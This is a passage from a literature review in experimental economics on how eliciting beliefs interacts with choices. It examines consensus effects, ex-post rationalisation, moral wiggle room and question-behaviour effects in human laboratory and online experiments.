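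Hoffmann's design can't separate these explanations because the people who stated beliefs with their choices differed from the others in three ways: they had thought about the opponent, committed themselves to a number, and had that number in front of them when they chose. A third group that had to think about the opponent without typing anything would help. If this group chose like the people who typed a belief, the typed number wouldn't be needed to explain the change. If it chose like the surprise group, thinking alone wouldn't be enough. But the experimenter would have to assume that people had thought just as hard without having to give an answer.

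### Shifting the stated belief at random

In a better test, the experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions of the same question, one of which leads them to state higher beliefs without telling them anything about the other players. If the two groups also make different choices, the stated number must have influenced the choice. Deliberation can't explain the difference if both versions make people think equally hard about the same thing. The consensus effect can't explain it either, because random assignment spreads generous and selfish people evenly across the two groups.

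Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found a way to shift stated beliefs like this. When people are unsure, they lean towards giving every available answer the same probability. The number of answers on the form therefore affects what they report. Zihlmann describes this as

stated belief = (1 − *w*) × latent belief + *w* × default,

where the default is the probability that an event would have if all the answers on the form were equally likely.

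In one experiment, 101 people said how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Some divided 100% between "first" and "not first", so the default was 50%. Others divided it among all four ranks, so the default was 25%. People given two options reported a 38% chance of ranking first on average, and people given four reported 22%, although both earned money for accuracy under the same rule. The 16-point difference is 64% of the 25-point difference between the defaults, so *w* is 0.64.

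Another experiment took place in a betting pool for the 2022 football World Cup. For each of four matches, some of the 415 bettors gave separate probabilities to a win for one team, a draw and a win for the other. The rest saw the draw combined with one team's win as a single answer. Splitting that answer in two raised its default from one half to two thirds, and the probability that bettors gave it rose from 54% to 62%. The grouping of the answers gave the bettors no information about the teams, so they had no good reason to change their minds.

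Zihlmann designed the study to recover latent beliefs, not to test alignment, but some of the data bear on it. The bettors also predicted the scores of the same four matches in the regular competition. If those bets had followed the stated probabilities, they should have differed between the two groups. For example, one group gave a Serbian win or a draw against Switzerland an average probability of 40%, and the other gave it 53%, so the first group should have backed Switzerland more often. The groups' bets did not differ significantly for any match, with p-values between 0.32 and 0.91.

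This is weak evidence against alignment. Zihlmann does not report whether bettors stated the probabilities before or after betting, and if they bet first, the stated probabilities can't have influenced their bets. Bettors were also competing against each other, so they may have had strategic reasons to predict an unlikely score. A shift of a few percentage points changes a bet only if the bettor was nearly undecided. With about 200 bettors in each group, the share backing a given result would have to differ by around 10 points between the groups to stand out from chance.

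In the ranking experiment, participants stated their chance of coming first before naming their most likely rank. Among those who had reported the lower chances, 15% named first place, compared with 17% of the others. The stated probability seems to have had little effect on the next answer, even though both concerned the same event. But the sample is small, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to 16 percentage points. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose by naming a rank, so their answer is more a second report of belief than a choice.

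There is almost no direct evidence that people change their choices to fit their stated beliefs about others. Falk and Zimmermann randomly varied whether people made an earlier statement, but this also varied how much people had thought about the matter. Hoffmann recorded choices in games but did not shift the beliefs. Zihlmann did shift them, but measured no later choice in a game. The existing results are consistent with either a moderate effect or none.

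An experiment could combine the missing parts by having ten people play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each person first gives probabilities for how many of the other nine will cooperate, then chooses whether to cooperate. One version of the form offers two answers, "0 to 4" and "5 to 9". The other keeps "0 to 4" but lists 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 separately. The default probability that a majority cooperates is 50% in the first version and 83% in the second. If people give the default as much weight as the football bettors did (*w* = 0.45), the second version would raise the stated chance of a majority by 15 percentage points.

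Five separate answers for high cooperation might also draw attention to cooperation and change what people really expect. To check for this, the experimenter could show the two forms to other groups who read them but don't fill them in. If cooperation differed between these groups too, the form would be affecting choices even when people state no belief. Another group could copy a number supplied by the computer. If choices moved towards a copied number as much as towards a person's own stated belief, anchoring would be a better explanation than a wish to be consistent.

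The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a third of the shift in stated beliefs carries over to cooperation, as it would if *k* = 0.5 and cooperation rose one point for every point of belief. Cooperation would then differ by 5 points between the two forms. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the experimenter would need about 1,570 people for each form, roughly 25 times as many as Hoffmann had in each group.

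## Do people change the beliefs they report to fit a choice already made?

A surprise belief question asked after a one-shot choice cannot affect that choice. But the person answering knows what she chose and may want it to look sensible, so her stated belief may differ from her latent belief, even if she tries to answer honestly.

### Four ways a choice could bend a report

Bauer and Wolff consider four processes that could shift a belief after a choice: ex-post rationalisation, the consensus effect, wishful thinking and hindsight bias. Wishful thinking means giving an event a higher probability because one would like it to happen. Hindsight bias is the failure to set aside what one has since learned. A player with this bias reports a belief as if her opponent could have known what she was going to choose.

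In many games, these processes all push the report in the same direction. If two players earn money only by picking the same box, someone who picked box 2 may report that her partner probably did too, whether she is justifying her choice, projecting or hoping. Bauer and Wolff therefore used a game in which a player who matches her opponent wins nothing. Two players each pick one of four boxes in a row. A player wins €12 if her box is immediately to the left of her opponent's, and box 4 counts as being to the left of box 1. Half the time, a computer replaces a player's choice with a random box, and her winnings then depend on the computer's box.

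Suppose a player picks box 2 and the computer replaces it with box 3. The experimenter then asks her which box her opponent originally picked.

| Process | Box that she reports as more likely | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | 1 | It beats box 2, so it looks like the obvious reply to her choice |
| Consensus effect | 2 | She picked it herself |
| Ex-post rationalisation | 3 | Her own choice, box 2, would have beaten it |
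| Wishful thinking | 4 | The computer's box 3 beats it, so she would win €12 |

An unbiased player who chose box 2 because she expected her opponent to pick box 3 would also give box 3 a high probability. To distinguish her from a player who rationalises, Bauer and Wolff varied whom the question was about.

### The opponent, someone else, or everyone

Some participants stated how likely their own opponent was to have picked each box. Others answered the same question about a participant who was not their opponent. A third group estimated what percentage of all the other participants had picked each box. Economists usually ask about either the opponent or all the other participants, and they rarely explain why.

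A player's choice of box 2 looks like a mistake if she says that her opponent probably picked box 4. She can say this about a stranger without making her choice look wrong, because her opponent may have picked a different box. The same is true of her answers about the population, since she can be certain that her opponent picked box 3 and still think that nobody else in a group of twenty did. Rationalisation should therefore mainly affect answers about the opponent.

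Bauer and Wolff began with a simpler game, in which two players each win €7 if they pick different boxes. They analysed data from 145 people who played it 24 times with changing partners, without learning any results, and stated a belief right after each choice. A best response in this game is the box the partner is least likely to pick.

| Question about | Probability given to one's own box | Choices that were best responses | Choices of the box reported as most likely |
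|---|---|---|---|
| The population | 23.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| An unrelated other | 20.5% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| The opponent | 15.9% | 71.5% | 17.1% |

On all three measures, the opponent wording differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The number of people in the question therefore seems to matter less than whether the player's own earnings depend on them. Hedging can't explain the result, because a player who wanted insurance would have said that her opponent probably picked the same box as she did, and people's answers shifted the other way. Bauer and Wolff also never paid for a choice and a belief from the same round.

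The wording of the question may have affected more than the reported beliefs, because after the first round people knew what they would be asked. In an experiment in Bauer and Wolff's 2018 paper, a similar change of perspective altered choices. Each of 214 people named €27, €30 or €33 and could earn money from every other participant who named a different amount. When the instructions described a game against the whole group, 38% named €33, compared with 57% when the instructions first described a game against one opponent and then extended it to everyone (p = 0.019). A question about the opponent might likewise change the latent belief. But the gap between the opponent wording and the others was already present in the first three rounds of the box game, so it didn't need many rounds to develop.

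### How strong is the evidence for rationalisation?

Seventy people played the game with the computer's interventions and were asked about either their opponent or an unrelated person. *Biases in Belief Reports*, the published version of the study by Folli and Wolff (Bauer now publishes as Folli), gives these estimates for rounds in which the player's own choice counted.

| Extra probability, in percentage points | Question about the opponent | Question about an unrelated other |
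|---|---|---|
| The player's own box | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| The box that her choice would beat | 19.8 | 13.1 |

The extra 8 points for a player's own box are good evidence of a consensus effect when the question is about someone else. The evidence for rationalisation, the 6.7-point difference in the second row, is weaker (p = 0.095). Part of that difference also arises because probabilities must add up to 100. Someone who adds 8 points to her own box has to take them from the others, and if she reduces those in proportion, the box that her choice would beat loses about 4 points without any rationalisation.

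In an additional, more direct experiment, 86 people played the game of picking different boxes but stated their beliefs before choosing, when they had no choice to justify. With the opponent wording, they gave the box they then chose a probability of about 20%, compared with 15.9% among people who stated their beliefs after choosing (p = 0.028). With the unrelated-other wording, the order made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). Choice alignment would have lowered the probability when beliefs came first, because people who fit their choice to a stated belief pick the box they have just called unlikely. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so they may also have differed in other ways.

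Folli and Wolff found no evidence of hindsight bias or wishful thinking. For wishful thinking with the opponent wording, the estimate is −0.1 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −2 to 2. This estimate uses only rounds in which the computer had changed the player's box, because in other rounds wishful thinking and rationalisation favour the same box. In the rounds used, the consensus effect disappeared, and players gave half as much extra probability to the box that their own choice would have beaten. Folli and Wolff suspect that the computer's intervention detached people from the game. If so, it may also have weakened wishful thinking.

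### From one bias to two

The explanation changed between versions of the study. In Bauer's dissertation, *Three Essays on Beliefs in Behavioral Economics* (2017), and in the 2018 working paper, the bias depends on how the question is worded. People who think about their opponent rationalise, while people who think about others project their own choice onto them. In the 2022 article, this projection, or consensus effect, occurs with every wording, and rationalisation then partly or wholly reverses it when the question is about the opponent and matching would pay badly.

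This would explain a pattern in earlier research. Folli and Wolff list ten economics studies that found a consensus effect, all of which asked about the population, and ten that asked about the opponent and didn't find one. A consensus effect is easy to recognise only in games where matching the opponent's choice is a bad idea, because in other games a sensible player may expect a match anyway. But when matching is a bad idea, a question about the opponent also gives people a reason to report a belief that justifies their choice.

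The new evidence in the article comes from 222 people who played a coordination game twice. Two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. If both choose left, player A earns 220 points and player B earns 180. If both choose right, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each earns 100. After the first game, everyone switched roles and got a new partner. Someone who had just played as A now played as B and had to predict what another A would do. Her own earlier choice could guide her prediction, but she didn't need the prediction to justify that choice.

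People who had chosen left in the first game gave left a probability 23.5 points higher in the second than other people did. This difference was 0.6 points smaller with the opponent wording than with the population wording. Folli and Wolff conclude that the consensus effect is equally strong with both. However, the effect could still differ a fair amount between wordings, because an approximate 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −14 to 13 points.

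The result also doesn't show that choosing left changed anyone's belief. Someone who sees left as the natural choice for everybody would expect others to choose it even before she chose it herself. Folli and Wolff define the consensus effect as a shift in belief after the choice, because an earlier shift would already be part of the latent belief that experimenters want to measure. Their coordination game can't distinguish a shift after the choice from one before it.

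Their model does show how two successive shifts would change a report. Suppose the computer did not change the choice of the player who picked box 2 in the game with the €12 prize. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Probability that the opponent picked | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent belief when she chose | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| After a consensus effect | 16% | 40% | 28% | 16% |
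| After rationalisation as well | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |

She chose well, because box 2 beats box 3, which she thought the most likely. The consensus effect then treats her own choice as evidence about her opponent. Here it gets a weight of one fifth:

new belief = 0.8 × latent belief + 0.2 × own choice.

If she reported this belief, an experimenter would conclude that she had made a mistake, since the best response to it is box 1. In the model, she finds a mismatch between her belief and her choice uncomfortable, but she finds it harder to change a belief a lot than a little. If the discomfort is strong enough, she makes the smallest change that justifies her choice, which is to raise box 3 until it ties with box 2.

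### Whom should the experimenter ask about?

In 2018, Bauer and Wolff advised asking people about their opponent before the choice, or possibly at the same time. In 2022, Folli and Wolff recommended asking about unrelated others or the population when matching the opponent would pay badly. They wrote that asking about the opponent produces a report that is distorted twice instead of once.

A second distortion can make a reported belief more accurate. In the illustration, rationalisation partly undoes the shift caused by the consensus effect, so the final report is closer to the latent belief than it would be with the consensus effect alone. Folli and Wolff accept that this can happen, and that the two distortions could even cancel out. They still prefer a single distortion because an experimenter at least knows its direction, whereas nobody can measure how far two opposite distortions offset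 each other.

They also suggest considering beliefs stated before the choice, which neither process can affect, but warn that asking first may change the choice, as it did in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment. They found no way of asking that avoids both problems.

### Did selfish players lie about their beliefs?

People in these experiments earned money for accurate beliefs and had done nothing they might be ashamed of. Someone who has treated another person badly has a stronger reason to distort the beliefs she reports. *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?* (Andreoni and Sanchez, 2014) tested this with a trust game. The first player has $10 and sends the second either all of it or $2. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player returns either half or one sixth of the tripled amount. The experimenter sometimes forces the first player to send all $10.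 Both players know the probability of this, but the second can't see whether it happened.

The 82 participants made decisions for six values of this probability, from 0 to 100%. They learned that they would have to state beliefs only after making these decisions. Second players wrote down how likely they thought it was that the first player had chosen to send $10, and were not paid for accuracy. They then filled in a form about how they wanted to be paid. Like Healy's list of choices, each row offered either the outcome of the game or a lottery over the same two amounts. The row in which a player switched from one to the other showed how likely she thought the higher amount was. According to informal interviews afterwards, participants didn't realise that this form measured their beliefs.

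Andreoni and Sanchez focus on 15 of the second players, whom they call selfish and sophisticated. These players returned the smaller share of the large transfer every time, and understood that the higher amount was certain when the experimenter always forced the transfer. When no transfer was forced, they said there was a 16% chance that the first player had sent $10. Their payment choices implied 31%, and the true figure was 39%. The gap grew to more than 40 points as forced transfers became more common. Andreoni and Sanchez concluded that these players knew how generous others were and understated it to excuse themselves.

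Their later article, *Fooling Myself or Fooling Observers?*, asks whether the players were trying to convince themselves or other people. A player who had convinced herself that her partner was selfish should have been just as pessimistic when she chose how to be paid. These players weren't, so Andreoni and Sanchez think the players cared mainly about how they looked to others.

But the stated belief covers only what the first player chose, while the payment form also covers forced transfers. If a player thinks there is a chance *q* that the first player chose to send $10, and the experimenter forces that transfer with probability *p*, she should put her chance of receiving $10 at *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The third column below applies this formula to the 15 players' stated beliefs.

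| Chance of a forced transfer | Stated chance that the first player chose $10 | Implied chance of receiving the large transfer | Chance revealed by the payment form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 15% | 19% | 37% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 52% | 48% |
| 60% | 19% | 68% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% | 100% | 99% |

Andreoni and Sanchez compare the second column with the fourth, but for players who understood the form, the third column is the right comparison. With it, the gap disappears when forced transfers are common. The gap remains when they are rare or impossible, but cooperative players show it too, and they have no selfish choice to excuse. With no forced transfers, the gap among players who understood the form was 15 points for selfish players and 25 for cooperative ones. Among the other players, it was 12 and 20 points, respectively. Something about the form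 may have raised everyone's revealed belief, for instance a habit of switching near the middle of a list.

Andreoni and Sanchez rejected the possibility that money had simply made people think harder, because only the selfish and sophisticated group showed a large gap. But their figures for the cooperative players don't support this argument. The experiment shows that an unpaid statement and a paid choice can imply quite different beliefs, but it is weak evidence that selfish people in particular misstate theirs.

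### Reciprocity, projection or excuse?

In many experiments, players who act selfishly report that they expected others to be selfish. One explanation is reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and selfishness with selfishness, which leads players to act selfishly because they expect others to. Another is the consensus effect, where selfish people expect others to be selfish because they assume others are like them. A third is ex-post rationalisation, where people who have already chosen selfishly report this expectation because it makes them look better.

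In the trust game, second players decided separately how much to return if they received the large transfer and if they received the small one. When the experimenter never forced a transfer, the large one was always the first player's deliberate choice, so a second player who had thought it unlikely still had no reason to return less of it. Reciprocity therefore can't explain a link in this case between expecting little and returning little.

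The selfish and sophisticated players stated the lowest beliefs, and their payment choices also implied the lowest beliefs, at 31% compared with 43% to 59% in the other groups. Players didn't recognise the payment choices as a question about beliefs, so they had no reason to use them to make excuses, and the pattern looks more like a consensus effect. However, the groups contained only 8 to 15 people, and cooperative players might just have preferred being paid by the game to being paid by a lottery.

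The 2014 paper goes further and reports no evidence that people repay kindness, although its participants' choices suggest that they do. When the large transfer was always voluntary, 32% of second players returned half of it, compared with 12% when there was a 60% chance that the experimenter had forced it. People who care about intentions would behave like this, but so would people looking for an excuse.

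A consensus effect can also be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about the other participants has only her own choice as evidence of theirs. Folli and Wolff cite experiments by Engelmann and Strobel in which the effect occurred only when people had no representative information about others. In an earlier experiment by Engelmann and Strobel, people who had such information gave their own choice too little weight compared with the choices of others.

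Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011), in *Conveniently Upset*, varied how tempting it was for people to be selfish, then measured their beliefs about others. One player, the dictator, could take tokens from another, the recipient, who could accept a side payment that made the total smaller for both. Dictators who could take a larger share took more, and they were also more likely to report that the recipient had accepted the side payment. These dictators also gave higher estimates of how many recipients acted unfairly.

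Reciprocity alone can't explain why people think worse of the recipient when they have a greater opportunity to take. A consensus effect could contribute, since someone who has just taken more might conclude that people are greedy, although the recipient faced a different kind of decision. Di Tella and Perez-Truglia propose that people distort their beliefs to avoid being generous. If they do this before choosing, the distorted belief is their latent belief, so even an honest report of it would be self-serving.

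### Best-response rates measured after the choice

Wolff and Folli (2024) consider the best-response rates in the literature far too low to be explained by ordinary error rates of 5% to 10%, and the rates also vary widely between studies. Unstable beliefs may explain some of this, but the wording of the question matters too. In the game of picking different boxes, the rate was 50% when the question was about the population and 72% when it was about the opponent. When people answered about their opponent before choosing, the rate was 57%, which Bauer and Wolff consider a plausible true rate.

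In the 2018 paper, they also tried to correct the reports from the game with the €12 prize by subtracting the biases they had estimated. They left out reports of complete certainty and those with more than one best response. For the remaining reports, the correction lowered the best-response rate from 55% to 46% with the opponent wording and raised it from 42% to 45% with the unrelated-other wording. They took the near-equal results as a sign that they had missed no important bias. But they had estimated the biases partly from the difference between the wordings, so subtracting those biases was bound to remove much of that difference. The 2022 article omits the correction.

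The delay between the choice and the question about beliefs may matter as much as the question's wording. In Bauer and Wolff's study, participants' choices fitted their beliefs about the opponent better when they stated each belief right after the choice than when they stated it first. When Hoffmann asked people for their beliefs by surprise, after they may have forgotten their choices, the fit was worse than when they chose and stated their beliefs together. People can only justify choices they remember, so asking right away may make them look too consistent, and asking much later may make them look too inconsistent.

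The direction of the error also depends on the game. In games where matching others' choices pays badly, the consensus effect makes people look less consistent than they are, so Folli and Wolff treat the consistency rate from a population question as a lower bound. In a public goods game, both the consensus effect and rationalisation can move a conditional cooperator's reported belief towards her own contribution. Asking about strangers may remove the rationalisation, but the consensus effect would still make her contribution look more closely tied to her beliefs than it was.

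## Does guessing what others do change selfish or dishonest choices?

Asking people how many others lie or act selfishly could change their own choices. They may behave better because the question reminds them that there is a right thing to do, or worse because they answer that most people are selfish and treat that answer as an excuse.

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. Asking players how many people lie brings up a descriptive norm, but it may also remind them of the injunctive norm against lying. If some players respond to this reminder and others take the question as an excuse to lie, the average choice may hardly change.

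A direct moral reminder does seem to work. *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017) reports that people behaved more generously and cooperatively in anonymous one-shot games after answering the question "what's the morally right thing to do?" The effect carried over to a later choice in a different setting, although participants may just have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. A belief question is a weaker reminder, because it is only about what people do.

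Evidence also suggests that people make guesses that suit them. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue found in *Belief elicitation under competing motivations* that when accuracy earned no reward, people who donated nothing reported that giving was rare. A simple payment for accuracy did not reduce this bias, but a method that made the reward more prominent did. These guesses look like excuses, but the finding doesn't show that making them leads anyone to give less.

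### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced the moral wiggle room game in 2007 to study people who avoid learning whether their choices hurt someone. One player, the dictator, chooses between A and B. The game has two equally likely versions, and she doesn't know which one she is playing. In both versions, she earns 6 from A and 5 from B.

| | A: dictator, recipient | B: dictator, recipient |
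|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | 6, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Aligned interests | 6, 5 | 5, 1 |

The dictator can click a button to see the recipient's payoffs for free, and the recipient never learns whether she did. If she doesn't look, either option gives the recipient 3 on average, so she may as well take the 6. If she looks, she may find that taking the 6 costs the recipient 4. The ignorance rate is the share of dictators who don't look.

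Hua (2025), in *I didn't know either*, had 1,020 people in the United States play this game online. After a practice screen, they all predicted what percentage of dictators in a similar experiment had looked. They earned an extra 50 cents if their prediction was more accurate than most other people's. Some participants then went straight to their own decision. Others first learned that either 10%, 30% or 70% of dictators in an earlier experiment had not looked.

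In all, 370 people stayed ignorant, and 85% of them took the 6. Among those who looked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 78% chose the equal split. People who had heard that 70% of others stayed ignorant were 12 percentage points more likely to stay ignorant themselves than people who had heard that 10% did (p < 0.01).

These results offer little support for the idea that people use others' ignorance as an excuse. If they did, people who had expected most dictators to look should have looked less often after hearing that 70% had not, but they did not look significantly less often. The strongest reaction was among the 206 people who had expected most dictators to stay ignorant. Those who heard that only 10% had were about 20 percentage points less likely to stay ignorant themselves than the others in this group.

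Hua also varied when people learned that they would be dictators. Those who knew before predicting made much the same predictions as those who found out afterwards (p = 0.75), even though they could have prepared an excuse by guessing that few others looked. Without feedback, pessimists were 40% more likely to stay ignorant than optimists. The pessimists may have used their predictions as an excuse, but a consensus effect or a wish to do what others do would produce the same pattern.

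### A fall from 62% to 32%

Everyone in the experiment made a prediction, so random assignment can show the effect of the feedback but not of asking for a prediction. Hua estimated the effect of asking by comparing the participants who got no feedback with people who had made no predictions, from an earlier study by Grossman, Hua and others. Both studies recruited from the same online pool and used nearly identical instructions. The ignorance rate was 62% in the earlier study and 32% in the new one.

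Chance can't explain a gap this large with 259 people in the no-feedback group, but other differences between the studies might. In the earlier study, the share of dictators who stayed ignorant fell from about 70% to about 30% when they couldn't choose between A and B until they had decided whether to look. So a change to the screen can have as large an effect as asking supposedly does. The new study also added the practice screen, where people could click the button before it counted. Hua cites another experiment in which 60% stayed ignorant despite a practice round, but the recipient there was a charity.

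The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Telling people what others had done changed ignorance by 8 to 12 points, so it would be surprising if asking them to guess changed it by 30. The comparison isn't conclusive, because everyone who was told had already guessed, and guessing may already have had most of the possible effect.

### Randomised tests of related questions

In *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs*, D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2016) had 204 people play a bribery game and randomised the order of questions about what people approve of. In the game, a firm can offer an official a bribe. If the official accepts, both gain three times the bribe and a citizen loses seven times the bribe. The citizen can then pay to punish them.

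Half the participants played first and then rated how socially appropriate it was to offer a bribe, accept one or punish those involved. The others gave their ratings before they played. A rating earned 50 pence if it matched a randomly drawn participant's rating, so people had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion. Nobody knew what the second part would involve until everyone had finished the first.

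If the rating task reminded people of a norm against corruption, those who did it first should have offered fewer bribes and punished more. The results were slightly in that direction. Among firms, 32% offered no bribe when they rated first, compared with 27% when they played first (p = 0.595). Citizens who rated first spent an average of 2.35 units punishing the firm for the largest bribe, while those who played first averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 units for every size of bribe. This was the clearest difference in how people played (p = 0.062), but it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

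Each group had only 34 firms, so the approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in the share offering no bribe is wide, from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 28. Playing first did not noticeably change the ratings either. People who had just offered or accepted a bribe condemned bribery about as strongly as people who had not yet played.

D'Adda and colleagues compared their results with those of three other experiments in which participants answered questions about norms before making a choice. They measured each effect in standard deviations of the behaviour studied.

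| Experiment | Behaviour | Effect of asking about norms first |
|---|---|---|
| Krupka and Weber (2009) | Giving to a stranger | 0.80, significant |
| Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) | Offers that the other player can refuse | 0.40, not significant |
| Barr and colleagues (2015) | Discrimination between recipients | Small, not significant |

Krupka and Weber's dictators gave more when they first reported their views about fairness. D'Adda and colleagues suggest that the question may have mattered less in their game because the instructions mentioned bribes and corruption, which could already have reminded participants of the norm. If so, questions should matter more in a neutrally worded game such as Hua's, where the dictator was called "Person 1". But the studies also differed in how they asked about norms, and none of the questions was simply about how often others behave badly.

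Guerra and Zizzo's *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs* (2002), the working paper behind their 2004 article, examines trust responsiveness, the tendency to repay trust because you believe someone has placed it in you. They used two trust games and three conditions: no belief question, a belief question, and a belief question followed by passing on a summary of the answers. They found trust responsiveness in all three conditions, "insofar as we can tell". This supports the view that the question does not create the link between beliefs and trustworthy behaviour. It is weaker evidence on whether the question reminds people of norms, because a reminder could make everyone more trustworthy without changing that link.

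### Hua's randomised test

Hua registered a direct test in July 2025 and finished collecting data on 22 August. The plan's subtitle, "Forecasting Others' Actions Reduces Moral Wiggle Room", is a hypothesis. The registration lists no paper, results or public data, so the main experiment does not yet support any conclusion.

| Task | What varies at random | Planned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Moral wiggle room game | Guess before or after deciding, plus two additional groups | 460 to 800 |
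| Private die roll | Guess before or after reporting, and the wording of the question | 600 to 900 |
| Binary dictator game | Guess before or after choosing, and the option the question highlights | 320 to 720 |

The original plan for the wiggle room game included a placebo group, whose members would estimate something unrelated, such as daily coffee consumption, before deciding. The aim was to test whether guessing about other dictators matters more than answering any question at all. On 7 August, after a first phase with 175 people, Hua dropped the placebo group, partly to save money, explaining that there was "virtually no difference" between this group and the people who first guessed how many others had looked.

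That result counts against the idea that guessing reminds people of a norm, because a question about coffee shouldn't remind anyone to consider the recipient. In the same phase, the ignorance rate was 45% among people who guessed about others first and 53% among those who guessed afterwards. If the three groups were about equal in size, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of guessing first runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 10. The first phase is therefore too small to settle whether guessing works as a norm reminder, and the larger sample can't settle it either because the placebo group was dropped.

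Hua expected prosocial people to react most, and identified them by how they divided money with another participant at the end of the session. About 60% qualified. According to the plan, 33% of these prosocial people stayed ignorant if they guessed first and 21% if they guessed afterwards, the opposite of the overall pattern.

These two figures may be reversed. With the figures as printed, the total could reach 53% only if practically everyone else who guessed afterwards stayed ignorant. If the figures are switched, the ignorance rate among the remaining people is about 81% when they guessed first and 83% when they guessed afterwards, which would fit Hua's statement that prosocial people were mainly responsible for the difference.

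The August amendment also raised the stakes in the conflicting version. The selfish option now paid the dictator 70 and the recipient nothing, instead of 60 and 10, while the fair option still paid 50 each. Hua limited the main analysis to data collected after this change, so the first-phase data, which helped shape the hypothesis, do not count as confirming it. The plan called for about 170 people in each of the two main groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. If the true difference is 8 points, as in the first phase, the chance is only about 30%.

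Hua added two groups to help explain any effect. One group sees all the payoffs from the start. In the other, the hidden payoff is the dictator's own, so she has no selfish reason to avoid looking. If many people in that group still don't look, some people in the ordinary game probably don't look because they aren't paying attention. A question about how many people looked might then work by drawing attention to the button, without reminding anyone of a norm.

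The binary dictator game avoids this problem because it has no button. People choose either 70 for themselves and nothing for the recipient, or 50 each. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register their experiments, shows that Hua added this game on 20 August, with at least 320 participants. With 320, the experiment would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points slightly less than half the time. It would need about 720 to detect that difference 80% of the time.

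A day later, another change to the AEA RCT Registry entry made recruitment for this game depend on whether the effect looked absent or "sufficiently large". Stopping early can save money, but testing more than once makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Testing at the 5% level after 320 people and, if necessary, again after 720 would detect an effect about 8% of the time even if there were none. The final analysis would have to correct for this.

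### Reminder or choice alignment?

Even if people who guess first were clearly less likely to stay ignorant, this would not prove that the question reminded them of a norm, because they might have changed their choice to fit the belief they had stated. Hua's mock-up of the decision screen makes the second explanation more likely, because it shows people their prediction again just before they decide whether to look.

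The die-roll task can separate the two explanations. People roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest people should report a 5 or a 6 about a third of the time, so a much larger share suggests that some of the group lied. In a pilot, only 2 of 46 people appeared to lie when they rolled a virtual die on the experimenter's page. When 54 others used their own die or an outside app, their reports were significantly skewed. Hua therefore decided not to pay for accurate guesses, because payment might suggest that the experimenter could check who had lied.

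Some participants estimate how many other people "intentionally misreported" their number, and some estimate how many "truthfully reported" it. Saying that 30% lied expresses the same belief as saying that 70% told the truth. Under choice alignment, the wording should affect lying only if it changes the belief that people state. If the question acts as a norm reminder, the wording could affect lying even when the stated belief stays the same, and Hua predicts fewer high reports when the question mentions truthful reporting.

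Suppose that, before making their own choice, people asked how many others lied guess 30% on average, while people asked how many told the truth guess 60%, which implies that 40% lied. Choice alignment would then lead to more lying among those asked about truth-telling, because their stated beliefs are more cynical, while a reminder of honesty would lead to less. If asking about truth-telling instead made stated beliefs less cynical, both explanations would predict less lying, so the experiment could not separate them. If it changed lying but not stated beliefs, alignment would be an unlikely cause.

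The word "misreported" could also make people feel watched, as the virtual die seems to have done, and so lie less with that wording. This could hide the effect of a reminder in the other version. People who guess only after reporting provide a check if the question comes as a surprise, because its wording can't affect a number they have already reported.

Hua planned at least 150 people for each combination of wording and timing. If about 45% of people report a 5 or a 6 on their first roll, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 16 percentage points between the two wordings. Participants also report six more rolls, which would make smaller differences easier to detect.

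## Does predicting one's own behaviour change it?

The question–behaviour effect is a change in a behaviour caused by asking people about it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have long tested for it by asking people what they will do, then checking whether they do it more often than people who weren't asked. Some laboratory experiments suggest that people like their actions to match their words. If so, this preference should be clearest when people predict their own behaviour.

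### From charity collectors to car buyers

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the first studies in 1980. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) describe one of them in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*. Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When they were actually asked to collect, 31% of the whole prediction group agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing", because people greatly overestimated how helpful they would normally be, but making the prediction brought their behaviour closer to it. Even so, at most 63% of those who predicted they would agree can have done so.

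Greenwald and colleagues tried the same method on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they phoned 60 students who said they were registered to vote and asked whether they knew where and when to vote. They also asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote and, if so, why. All 32 said yes. Counting those who claimed to have voted elsewhere, 88% of this group voted, compared with 64% of the others. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 44 percentage points, but a more cautious version of the significance test gives a p-value above 0.05. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about 10 points, which was not significant.

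The callers had taken each student's full name and mentioned that they might call again, so students who predicted that they would vote may have expected someone to check whether they did. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that Sherman's procedures give some reason to think the effect doesn't depend on that expectation.

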